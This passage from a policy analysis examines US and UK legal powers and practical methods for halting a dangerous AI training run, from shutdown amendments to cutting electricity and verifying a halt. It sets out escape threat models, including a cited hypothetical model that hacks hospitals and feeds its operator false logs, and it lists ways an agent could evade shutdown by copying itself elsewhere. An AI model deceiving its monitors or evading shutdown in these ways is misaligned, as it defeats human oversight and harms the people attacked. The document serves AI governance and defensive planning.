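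The FRONTIER Act is more precise about the scale of harm, but it does not define "impending" or "material". Its precise threshold would also exclude a model that threatened to kill 40 people, unless the model also threatened enough property damage. Mowshowitz considers it valid to complain that such thresholds are too high. Nobody can list every dangerous thing that a future model might do, so a workable law probably has to leave some judgment to officials.

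CAISI could make that judgment more predictable by publishing, in advance, the tests it would use and the results it would consider worrying. Under the FRONTIER Act, if the commerce secretary has published methods relevant to a finding, the department must apply them in a written assessment before issuing a final order. But the bill does not require the secretary to publish any methods, and a secretary who published none would not have to make an assessment. Congress could fix this by giving CAISI a deadline for publishing its methods.

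## The proposed British power to shut down AI data centres

In spring 2026, before either of the US House bills appeared, the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled an amendment to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill under which a minister could shut down a data centre in an AI emergency. Eleven other MPs signed it, including two Conservatives, and ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, backed it. The government did not back it, and the amendment's wording would not have covered the training run in the test case.

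### What would count as an emergency

The amendment would not have created the power directly. It would have let ministers create "last-resort powers" later through regulations. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) sets out what a minister would need reasonable grounds to believe before using them:

- Someone or something has compromised the security or operation of a relevant computer system.
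- An AI system "used or deployed" by a data centre caused the compromise or contributed to it, whether it acted alone or a person directed it.
- The compromise poses a catastrophic risk.

The amendment defines a risk as catastrophic if it has a reasonable likelihood of causing or contributing to large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure or essential services, a significant loss of national security or defence capability, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the amendment sets no numerical threshold for deaths or damage.

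Economic damage alone would not meet the definition. The 2025 cyber-attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost an estimated £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, according to figures an MP gave in the parliamentary debate on the bill. The bill does not treat carmaking as an essential service, so a similar attack by an AI system would probably fall outside the definition.

In an emergency, the minister could shut down either the whole data centre or only the AI system involved. The narrower option would be important to a bank or hospital using the same building, because its own systems could keep running.

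### Why it would miss a training run

The amendment defines "used or deployed" as made available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers and operators of essential services. The developer in the test case has not released its model to anyone. There is also no compromise yet, only a finding that the model has a dangerous capability. Clause 43 of the government's bill covers the threat of a compromise, but Sobel's amendment requires an actual compromise.

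A government lawyer could try to get round the definition. The bill treats large data centres as essential services, so a developer that trains on its own large cluster would be an operator of an essential service. The lawyer could argue that the model is available to the developer, as such an operator, because its staff can use it. A court would probably find this strained, since people do not normally speak of making something available to themselves. Even if the argument worked, the minister would still need a compromise to use the power.

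The power could stop a training run by accident. If a released model running in the same data centre caused an emergency, the minister could close the whole centre, and the training would stop too.

Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* quotes Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, as saying that the amendment would help if the government believed superintelligent AI "is being developed on UK soil". The amendment's text is narrower and would not cover such a system unless the developer had already made it available. To do what Miotti described, the amendment would have to cover models in training and threatened compromises.

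### Duties on operators

One part of the amendment mentions training. It would require the regulations to impose duties on operators of data centres used for training, deploying or running AI. Operators would need the equipment to carry out a shutdown and a secure channel for receiving the minister's instructions, and they would have to hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening.

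Failing to meet these duties would be an offence. The regulations could let the minister, or someone the minister designated, close premises or turn off systems if they reasonably believed that an operator had committed the offence or might be about to. In theory, officials could therefore switch off a training cluster whose operator had refused to install the shutdown equipment. But the same provision refers to "any other action necessary to control the risk" from an AI emergency, which suggests that there must be an emergency before officials can use the power. A judge would also be suspicious if the minister had tolerated the missing equipment until AISI raised an alarm about the model.

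### Parliament and the High Court

Within seven days of ordering a shutdown, the minister would have to give Parliament a report with reasons and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. Neither House would have to approve the order, and the order would not expire. Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, so MPs would have had less control over the shutdown power than over general emergency powers.

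Melanie Ward, a Labour MP who spoke for the amendment, told the Commons that any operator given a direction would have an immediate right to High Court review (Hansard, 2026). The amendment guarantees less than that, because it requires the minister to tell an operator or provider about its right to go to the High Court only when officials have stepped in over a suspected offence. The court could then confirm, change or cancel the requirements, or order compensation.

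An operator that obeyed the original direction would have to seek ordinary judicial review, in which judges mainly consider whether a decision was lawful and seldom award damages. The amendment also does not make clear whether a developer that rented the machines could use the special route, although the developer would lose the most from an interrupted run.

### The government's answer

MPs debated the amendment on 16 June. Ward cited the American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, issued four days earlier, as a sign of how seriously Washington took the danger. MPs never voted on the amendment. A summary of the day on MP Valerie Vaz's website lists three votes, all on other proposals and all won by the government.

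In September Lord Clement-Jones supported the idea in the House of Lords, calling the powers a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it could damage critical infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The bill was then in Grand Committee, where peers debate amendments but do not vote on them.

Ministers seemed undecided at first. On 4 September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. A week later the government rejected the kill switch, arguing that models would remain available abroad. That argument applies at least as strongly to restricting access.

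Martin (2026) reports in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that peers defeated the government twice in October, over regular reviews of the law and a register of hostile foreign powers. Neither House is known to have voted on a shutdown power. By early December the two Houses were settling their last disagreements over the bill, too late to introduce a new subject. Supporters will probably need another bill, and Martin notes that this one had been in development for more than five years.

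### ControlAI's own bill

ControlAI has also drafted the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would clearly cover training. The bill would make it a crime to develop a system capable of overpowering or evading the British government, armed forces, intelligence services or police, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Intentionally working on AI that does AI research with little human direction would carry the same maximum.

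Under clause 29, the home secretary could give an emergency direction to a developer that had broken no law. The home secretary would need to reasonably believe that one of the listed skills of the developer's model had reached, or was approaching, a level that posed a material risk to national security. The direction could require the developer to stop an activity or stop using particular machines for up to six months. The home secretary could renew it after a review and a statement to Parliament.

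In the test case, the home secretary could issue this direction by Friday if AISI had found that the model was good at hacking without human help. A finding about pathogens would be less certain to qualify, because the draft covers a model that can design or produce a biological weapon "independently", with no meaningful human direction, and AISI might have found only that the model could help a person do so. The draft does not list escaping human control as a separate skill, although ministers could add it.

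The draft also deals with AISI's dependence on invitations. Companies that supply large amounts of computing power would have to record who used it and, as far as they knew, for what purpose. Inspectors could require a developer to let them, or experts working for the home secretary, test a model. Those experts could come from AISI, although the draft does not name it.

These powers accompany a ban on a kind of AI that nobody has built yet, and developers would keep disputing whether a given model was a step towards it. Parliament could adopt clause 29 and the inspection powers without the ban.

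### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience

An earlier proposal put more emphasis on gathering information. In September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that studies extreme risks, published a report on how the government should prepare for AI emergencies. According to Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the centre wanted a future AI bill to let the government obtain information from AI companies in a crisis, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. Companies would also have to report serious incidents, and the leading ones would take part in regular exercises.

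The centre slightly overstated the problem when it concluded that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act could probably stop a training run likely to cause serious harm within weeks, but they would not help officials discover the danger.

Sobel's amendment lacks this power to obtain information. Its duties fall on data centre operators, and an operator that rents out machines may know very little about the model its customer is training. A power to direct the AI company would apply to the people who understand the training run and can stop it properly, and it would still apply if the company moved the work to another building. The centre's third power, restricting access, would not help in the test case because outsiders have no access to the model.

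### Would AISI have to report first?

None of these proposals appears to require a finding by AISI before a minister acts. Sobel's amendment does not mention the institute. ControlAI's draft comes closest because an emergency direction must state the evidence or assessment behind it, but the home secretary could rely on anyone's assessment. Another clause in the draft would let the home secretary disclose only high-level conclusions from an inspector's tests, so a developer might learn that its model had failed without getting enough detail to dispute the result.

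Two other amendments to the cyber bill would have given AISI a role. According to UK Parliament records, one would have required the national cyber incident team to send AISI technical information within 72 hours about incidents that materially involved machine learning. Clement-Jones's separate proposal would have made AISI a regulator by letting it suspend the provision or deployment of AI systems itself. Neither amendment would have tied AISI's advice to a minister's order.

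Requiring a finding from AISI would improve Sobel's amendment. The minister's report to Parliament would contain technical evidence for MPs to debate, and a judge could compare the order with the danger AISI had described. A minister would also find it harder to shut down a data centre because of one alarming telephone call.

How much a required AISI finding would slow a shutdown depends on whether the harm has already begun. If an AI system is attacking the electricity grid, a minister may have only hours to act. AISI's cyber tests in July took four days to run, not counting the write-up. AISI also cannot demand access to a model, so if the law made its finding an absolute condition, a developer could block a shutdown by refusing to cooperate. In the test case, requiring a finding would add almost no delay because AISI already reported on Monday.

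Sobel's amendment covers only emergencies where a compromise has already happened. For those, it would make more sense to let the minister act first and require AISI's written assessment in the seven-day report to Parliament. If AISI did not support the shutdown, the minister would have to end it or explain publicly why it should continue. A power to stop training before any harm had occurred could reasonably require AISI's risk finding first. In both cases, AISI would need a right to test the model and some protection from the ministers it works for.

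### Models hosted abroad

The government's main objection applies most strongly to the kind of model that Sobel's amendment covers. If a minister closed a British data centre serving a released model, the company could switch its British users to computers in another country, perhaps within minutes. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) takes its headline from a blunt version of this argument about American AI.

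Miotti replies that criminals might use a British data centre to launch attacks, and closing it would at least stop the attacks running there. That is a fair answer for attacks that depend on those machines. The objection would be weaker against a power to halt training, since a developer would need much longer to find a new cluster abroad and move an unfinished run to it.

Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that the proposal was a necessary safeguard but solved only half the problem. He argued that reliance on foreign technology already gives other countries a kill switch over British infrastructure. Boost sells a British alternative, so he would benefit if the government agreed with him. But the June order against Anthropic supports his argument, because it cut off British users of Fable 5 overnight and British ministers had no say.

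### Investment

Ward argued that installing shutdown equipment would cost little compared with the losses from major cyber-attacks, but this answers only part of the objection. A company deciding where to build a data centre would probably worry more about the chance of a minister using the equipment than about its cost. Compensation for mistaken shutdowns would help, but Sobel's amendment expressly provides for it only in enforcement cases that go to the High Court.

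Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the European Union. She blames regulation for this. Britain had no AI shutdown power at the time, so the figures do not show how much such a power would affect releases. They do suggest that companies already consider national rules, and a vague power would give them another reason to launch elsewhere first.

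### Misuse by ministers

A minister could also abuse the power, for example by closing a data centre to punish a company that had embarrassed the government. The crudest attempts would fail because the power requires a compromised computer system. But phrases such as "significant degradation" of national security capabilities leave plenty of room for judgment, and nobody outside the government would have to agree with the minister's evidence before the power was used.

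Ward told MPs that the amendment included proportionality and accountability. The report and debate do provide some accountability, but the amendment's text contains no proportionality test. ControlAI's draft is better on this point because it requires the home secretary to consider the effect on lawful activities and whether a less restrictive measure would work. Sobel's amendment could have included that wording and made each shutdown expire after a fortnight unless both Houses voted to continue it.

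## Carrying out a halt at a data centre

A valid halt order still has to be carried out. Suppose the government in the test case had a suitable power and served its order on the developer by Thursday. If the developer obeyed, its engineers would end the run with a few commands. If it refused, or had lost control of the model, officials would need another way to stop the machines, most obviously by turning off the electricity.

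*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power fast enough to stop a model that had escaped control. It covers models already in service, so only some of its findings apply to a training run.

### Six ways to stop a model

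The white paper sets out a ladder of six responses, each more drastic than the last, and explains how each could fail:

1. The developer, or the company using the model, monitors it and notices the problem. The model may hide what it is doing, or nobody may be watching closely enough.
2. The developer or cloud provider disconnects the model from the network and cancels its passwords. It may have other passwords that nobody knows about.
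3. The developer shuts the model down. Copies may already be running on machines the developer doesn't control.
4. The data centre's operator turns off the machines. The operator may refuse or be unreachable, and a court order to overcome a refusal takes time.
5. Officials force internet carriers and other firms to cut the site's connections. They would have to reach many companies, and one missed connection could defeat the effort.
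6. A utility or grid operator cuts the electricity. Backup power may keep the site running, or the model may be using computers abroad.

Companies are working on the early steps of a halt. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it wanted "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

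Colgan and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show how the early steps could all fail. A mid-sized firm licenses an advanced model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. Over several weeks the model breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer cannot switch off the adapted version. Colgan and colleagues chose a moderate emergency because officials facing a threat to civilisation might quickly disregard the legal obstacles.

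If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, the government's realistic route would probably be through the courts. A judge might also order a utility to help. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order making a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled, partly because the company was a regulated utility. Disconnecting a large customer demands much more of a utility, so a judge might want to hear from the utility first. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) notes that a rogue agent might use such a delay to copy itself elsewhere.

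### Emergency power over electricity

The main federal emergency power over the grid is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act of 1935. In a war or an emergency, it lets the energy secretary order temporary connections between facilities and order the generation, delivery or transmission of electricity. The emergency can arise from a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment, or "other causes". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* counts 39 events in which the energy department used the power between 2000 and 1 October 2026, 23 of them caused by weather. An order that conflicts with environmental rules can last up to 90 days, and the secretary can renew it.

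The department can act fast enough for the test case. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, asked for an extension during a heat wave on 3 July 2026, and the department granted it the same day.

A recent ruling makes it difficult to argue that a dangerous model counts as an electricity emergency under the phrase "other causes". *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (D.C. Circuit, 11 September 2026) concerned the department's order that a Michigan coal plant stay open past its planned closing date. Judge Pillard wrote that the department must identify a risk of substantial harm from inadequate electricity supply, and that the risk must call for immediate action by the department in particular, rather than by the states.

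A CAISI finding that a model could help someone make a pathogen would therefore not justify an order under section 202(c). The department would have a better argument if CAISI found that the model was likely to attack power stations within days, because a successful attack could cause a shortage. The department would still have to interpret a power to require the delivery of electricity as a power to forbid it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department's published orders have not tested whether it can even make a generator reduce its output.

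The Department of Energy has used section 202(c) to help keep data centres running. Its *Order No. 202-26-33A* (2026), the July extension, let PJM tell data centres and other large customers to switch from grid power to their backup generators as a last resort before blackouts. The order excluded hospitals and other critical sites. The department gave PJM similar authority on 12 October, according to its *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026).

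Grid operators have the equipment to disconnect customers, and reliability standards require them to plan for disconnections when supplies run short. State regulators oversee local utilities, whose rules generally let them disconnect a customer for unpaid bills or unsafe wiring. Those rules were not written for a customer whose software endangers people in another state.

In Britain, emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act could require a network company to disconnect a site, if ministers could show that the Act's conditions were met.

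### Backup power

Even a lawful power cut might not stop a data centre from running. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Other accounts of grid faults show that data centres can switch quickly. In July 2024, data centres in Virginia that were using about 1,500 megawatts moved to backup power during a series of faults. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid, investigated. According to the American Public Power Association, NERC found that the data centres' own controls had reacted to changes in voltage, and that the utility had not disconnected any of them.

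On 22 July 2026, more than 3,000 megawatts of data centre demand left PJM's grid after a single fault, according to Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. Backup power can also cover longer outages. A substation fire in 2025 left data centres on backup power for several days, according to Virginia's environmental agency, which Gottlieb cites in *Data Centers and Outages*.

A few days of backup power could give a rogue agent enough time to copy itself elsewhere. Backup power would help much less with a training run that had two months left, because the site would need repeated fuel deliveries, which the government could try to stop. A developer might also have bought less backup equipment for training than for serving customers, since a training run can restart from a checkpoint after an outage.

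Permanent generators on the site are a bigger obstacle, since a utility cannot cut off electricity it does not supply. DiGangi (2026), in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*, reports that the Defense Department described an xAI data centre powered by a gas plant as critical to national security. To stop such a site, the government would need an order against the company that runs the generators, and it might also have to overcome objections from the Defense Department.

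Cutting off a huge customer without warning can also endanger the grid, because the sudden drop in demand leaves too much power on the system and can raise the voltage. After the July 2026 incident, PJM restored the balance within nine minutes, well inside the 30-minute standard, but it also had to act to lower the voltage. NERC had warned the industry about such risks in May, in an alert that also covered data centres with their own generators. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) says grid companies generally lacked sufficient procedures for dealing with these risks. A halt order should therefore let the site reduce its demand in stages agreed with the grid operator, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

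### Emergency power over networks

A president who could not cut the electricity might consider section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which includes a power to close communications facilities. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) describes this as a sweeping power available in wartime or a national emergency. But the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications § 606* sets different conditions for radio and wire.

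The president can close a radio station after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public peril or another national emergency. To close a facility for wire communication, which would include a fibre-optic cable, he must proclaim "a state or threat of war involving the United States". Congress added the power over wire in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. A U.S. Congress report on the legislation describes it as a power for a time of war or threat of war.

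A CAISI finding about a domestic company's model would not show a threat of war. If the country were already at war or close to it, the president could point out that the text does not expressly require the closure to relate to that conflict. He would still have to find the closure necessary for national security and defence. The power ends six months after the war or threat does, and the government must pay compensation if it takes over a facility for its own use. A company that willfully disobeyed would face a fine of at most $5,000, though an individual could go to prison for a year.

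Cutting a data centre's external network cables might not stop the training. The chips in a cluster exchange data over connections inside the building, so a run that needed nothing from outside could continue. The developer in the test case rents some of its computing, and if the run was spread across two sites, cutting the link between them would probably interrupt it. A network cut would be more useful for containment, because it would make the weights harder to steal and stop the model from sending a copy of itself over the internet.

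In a declared emergency, the president could use the radio power to close a satellite or mobile link, but a large data centre depends mainly on cables. Colgan and colleagues think the legal powers over networks are ill-suited to such a halt, untested, or both.

### Stopping a training run

Halting a training run avoids some of the problems described in the Brown paper. Serving a model takes far less computing than training it, so a model in service could be running at many small sites that are hard to find. Training an advanced model takes a very large number of chips, usually at one site or a few. The developer and the firms that supply its computing and electricity know where the chips are.

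The government in the test case could therefore address its order to people who can stop the run. The developer controls the training software. If the developer refused to stop the run, the firm that rents it computing power could turn off the machines, provided the order also bound that firm. A day's delay might do little harm, unless CAISI or AISI had found that the model was close to escaping or that thieves were about to take the weights.

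The checkpoints are harder to deal with than the run. Cutting the power stops the computation but leaves these saved files on disk, and someone who had copied one could run the half-trained model at another site on far fewer machines than the training needed. If the model had gained access to outside computers during reinforcement learning, officials would also have to find and stop any copies. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move elsewhere faster than officials can detect it and issue an order.

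### What a company that obeys would do

Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. This criticism is slightly harsh, because the AI Kill Switch Act would make companies maintain the means to shut a model down, and Sobel's amendment would have required shutdown equipment and regular exercises at data centres. But those provisions mainly concern the moment of shutdown, and a halt to training might have to last for months.

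The developer would first finish the current training step and save a checkpoint. For training to resume exactly where it stopped, the checkpoint would need to include the weights, the training software's other running values and the run's place in the training data. The order should forbid the developer from deleting this checkpoint or earlier ones without permission, because researchers might need them to see when the dangerous ability appeared.

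The developer would then have to secure every copy of the weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would fill two terabytes, and an ordinary ten-gigabit connection could send a copy out of the building in under half an hour. The developer would need to list the existing copies, move them to storage without an internet connection, and require two people to approve any access. It should also hand over its access logs from the days before the order, since the government's request on Monday would have warned anyone who wanted to take a copy.

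The order should let inspectors test the checkpoint on isolated machines. It should also say whether the developer may use the checkpoint's outputs to train another model. Otherwise, the developer could transfer some of what the first model had learned to the new one without restarting the original run.

### Proof that the run has not resumed

A halt would be easiest to check if the machines were left off. An inspector could seal the equipment and monitor the site's electricity use, including any power from its own generators. Leaving the machines idle would be expensive for the developer, which might want to use them to serve customers or train a harmless model.

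If the machines stay on, a fall in electricity use is weak evidence that training has stopped. Inspectors would have to check records of which programs ran on which chips, how much data moved between the chips and what files the programs saved. A company could alter its own records, so inspectors should compare them with those of the firm that rents it the computing power. They would probably also need to make surprise visits and interview engineers separately.

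The institute could record the sealed checkpoint's cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file, and calculate it again later. If the codes matched, the file had almost certainly not changed. But a match would not show whether someone had trained a copy on another computer.

To check for that, officials would need to look beyond the original site. They could ask large computing providers whether the developer or a connected company had suddenly rented a large number of chips. They could also ask executives to list in writing every site the company uses. Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency about something important is punishable by up to five years in prison. These checks would be fairly good at finding another very large run in the United States, but much worse at finding a small one, or one in a country that refused to help.

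### Who has the right to check

CAISI has no general right to enter a data centre, and a company could withdraw from its voluntary testing agreement as soon as it received a halt order. The Fourth Amendment also limits the inspections Congress can authorise. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. Courts make an exception for closely regulated industries such as mining, but AI development probably does not qualify yet.

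Inspectors might still get in under another law. If the government had issued the order under the Defense Production Act, Commerce could inspect records and premises under section 705 to enforce it. The department could presumably send CAISI's researchers as inspectors, with a warrant if the developer objected. If the government went to court to enforce an order, the judge could require sworn reports from the developer and appoint an independent monitor. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would already have licensed evaluators with regular access, who could check compliance sooner than a team that had never visited the site.

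AISI has no right of entry either. British emergency regulations could give its staff a temporary right, and the AI clause in the cyber bill might eventually give them a permanent one.

Both institutes would also need different staff for this work. Their researchers know how to test what a model can do, but confirming that thousands of chips are idle, or are doing only what the company says, requires people who run data centres. Most of those people work for the companies that the institutes would be checking.
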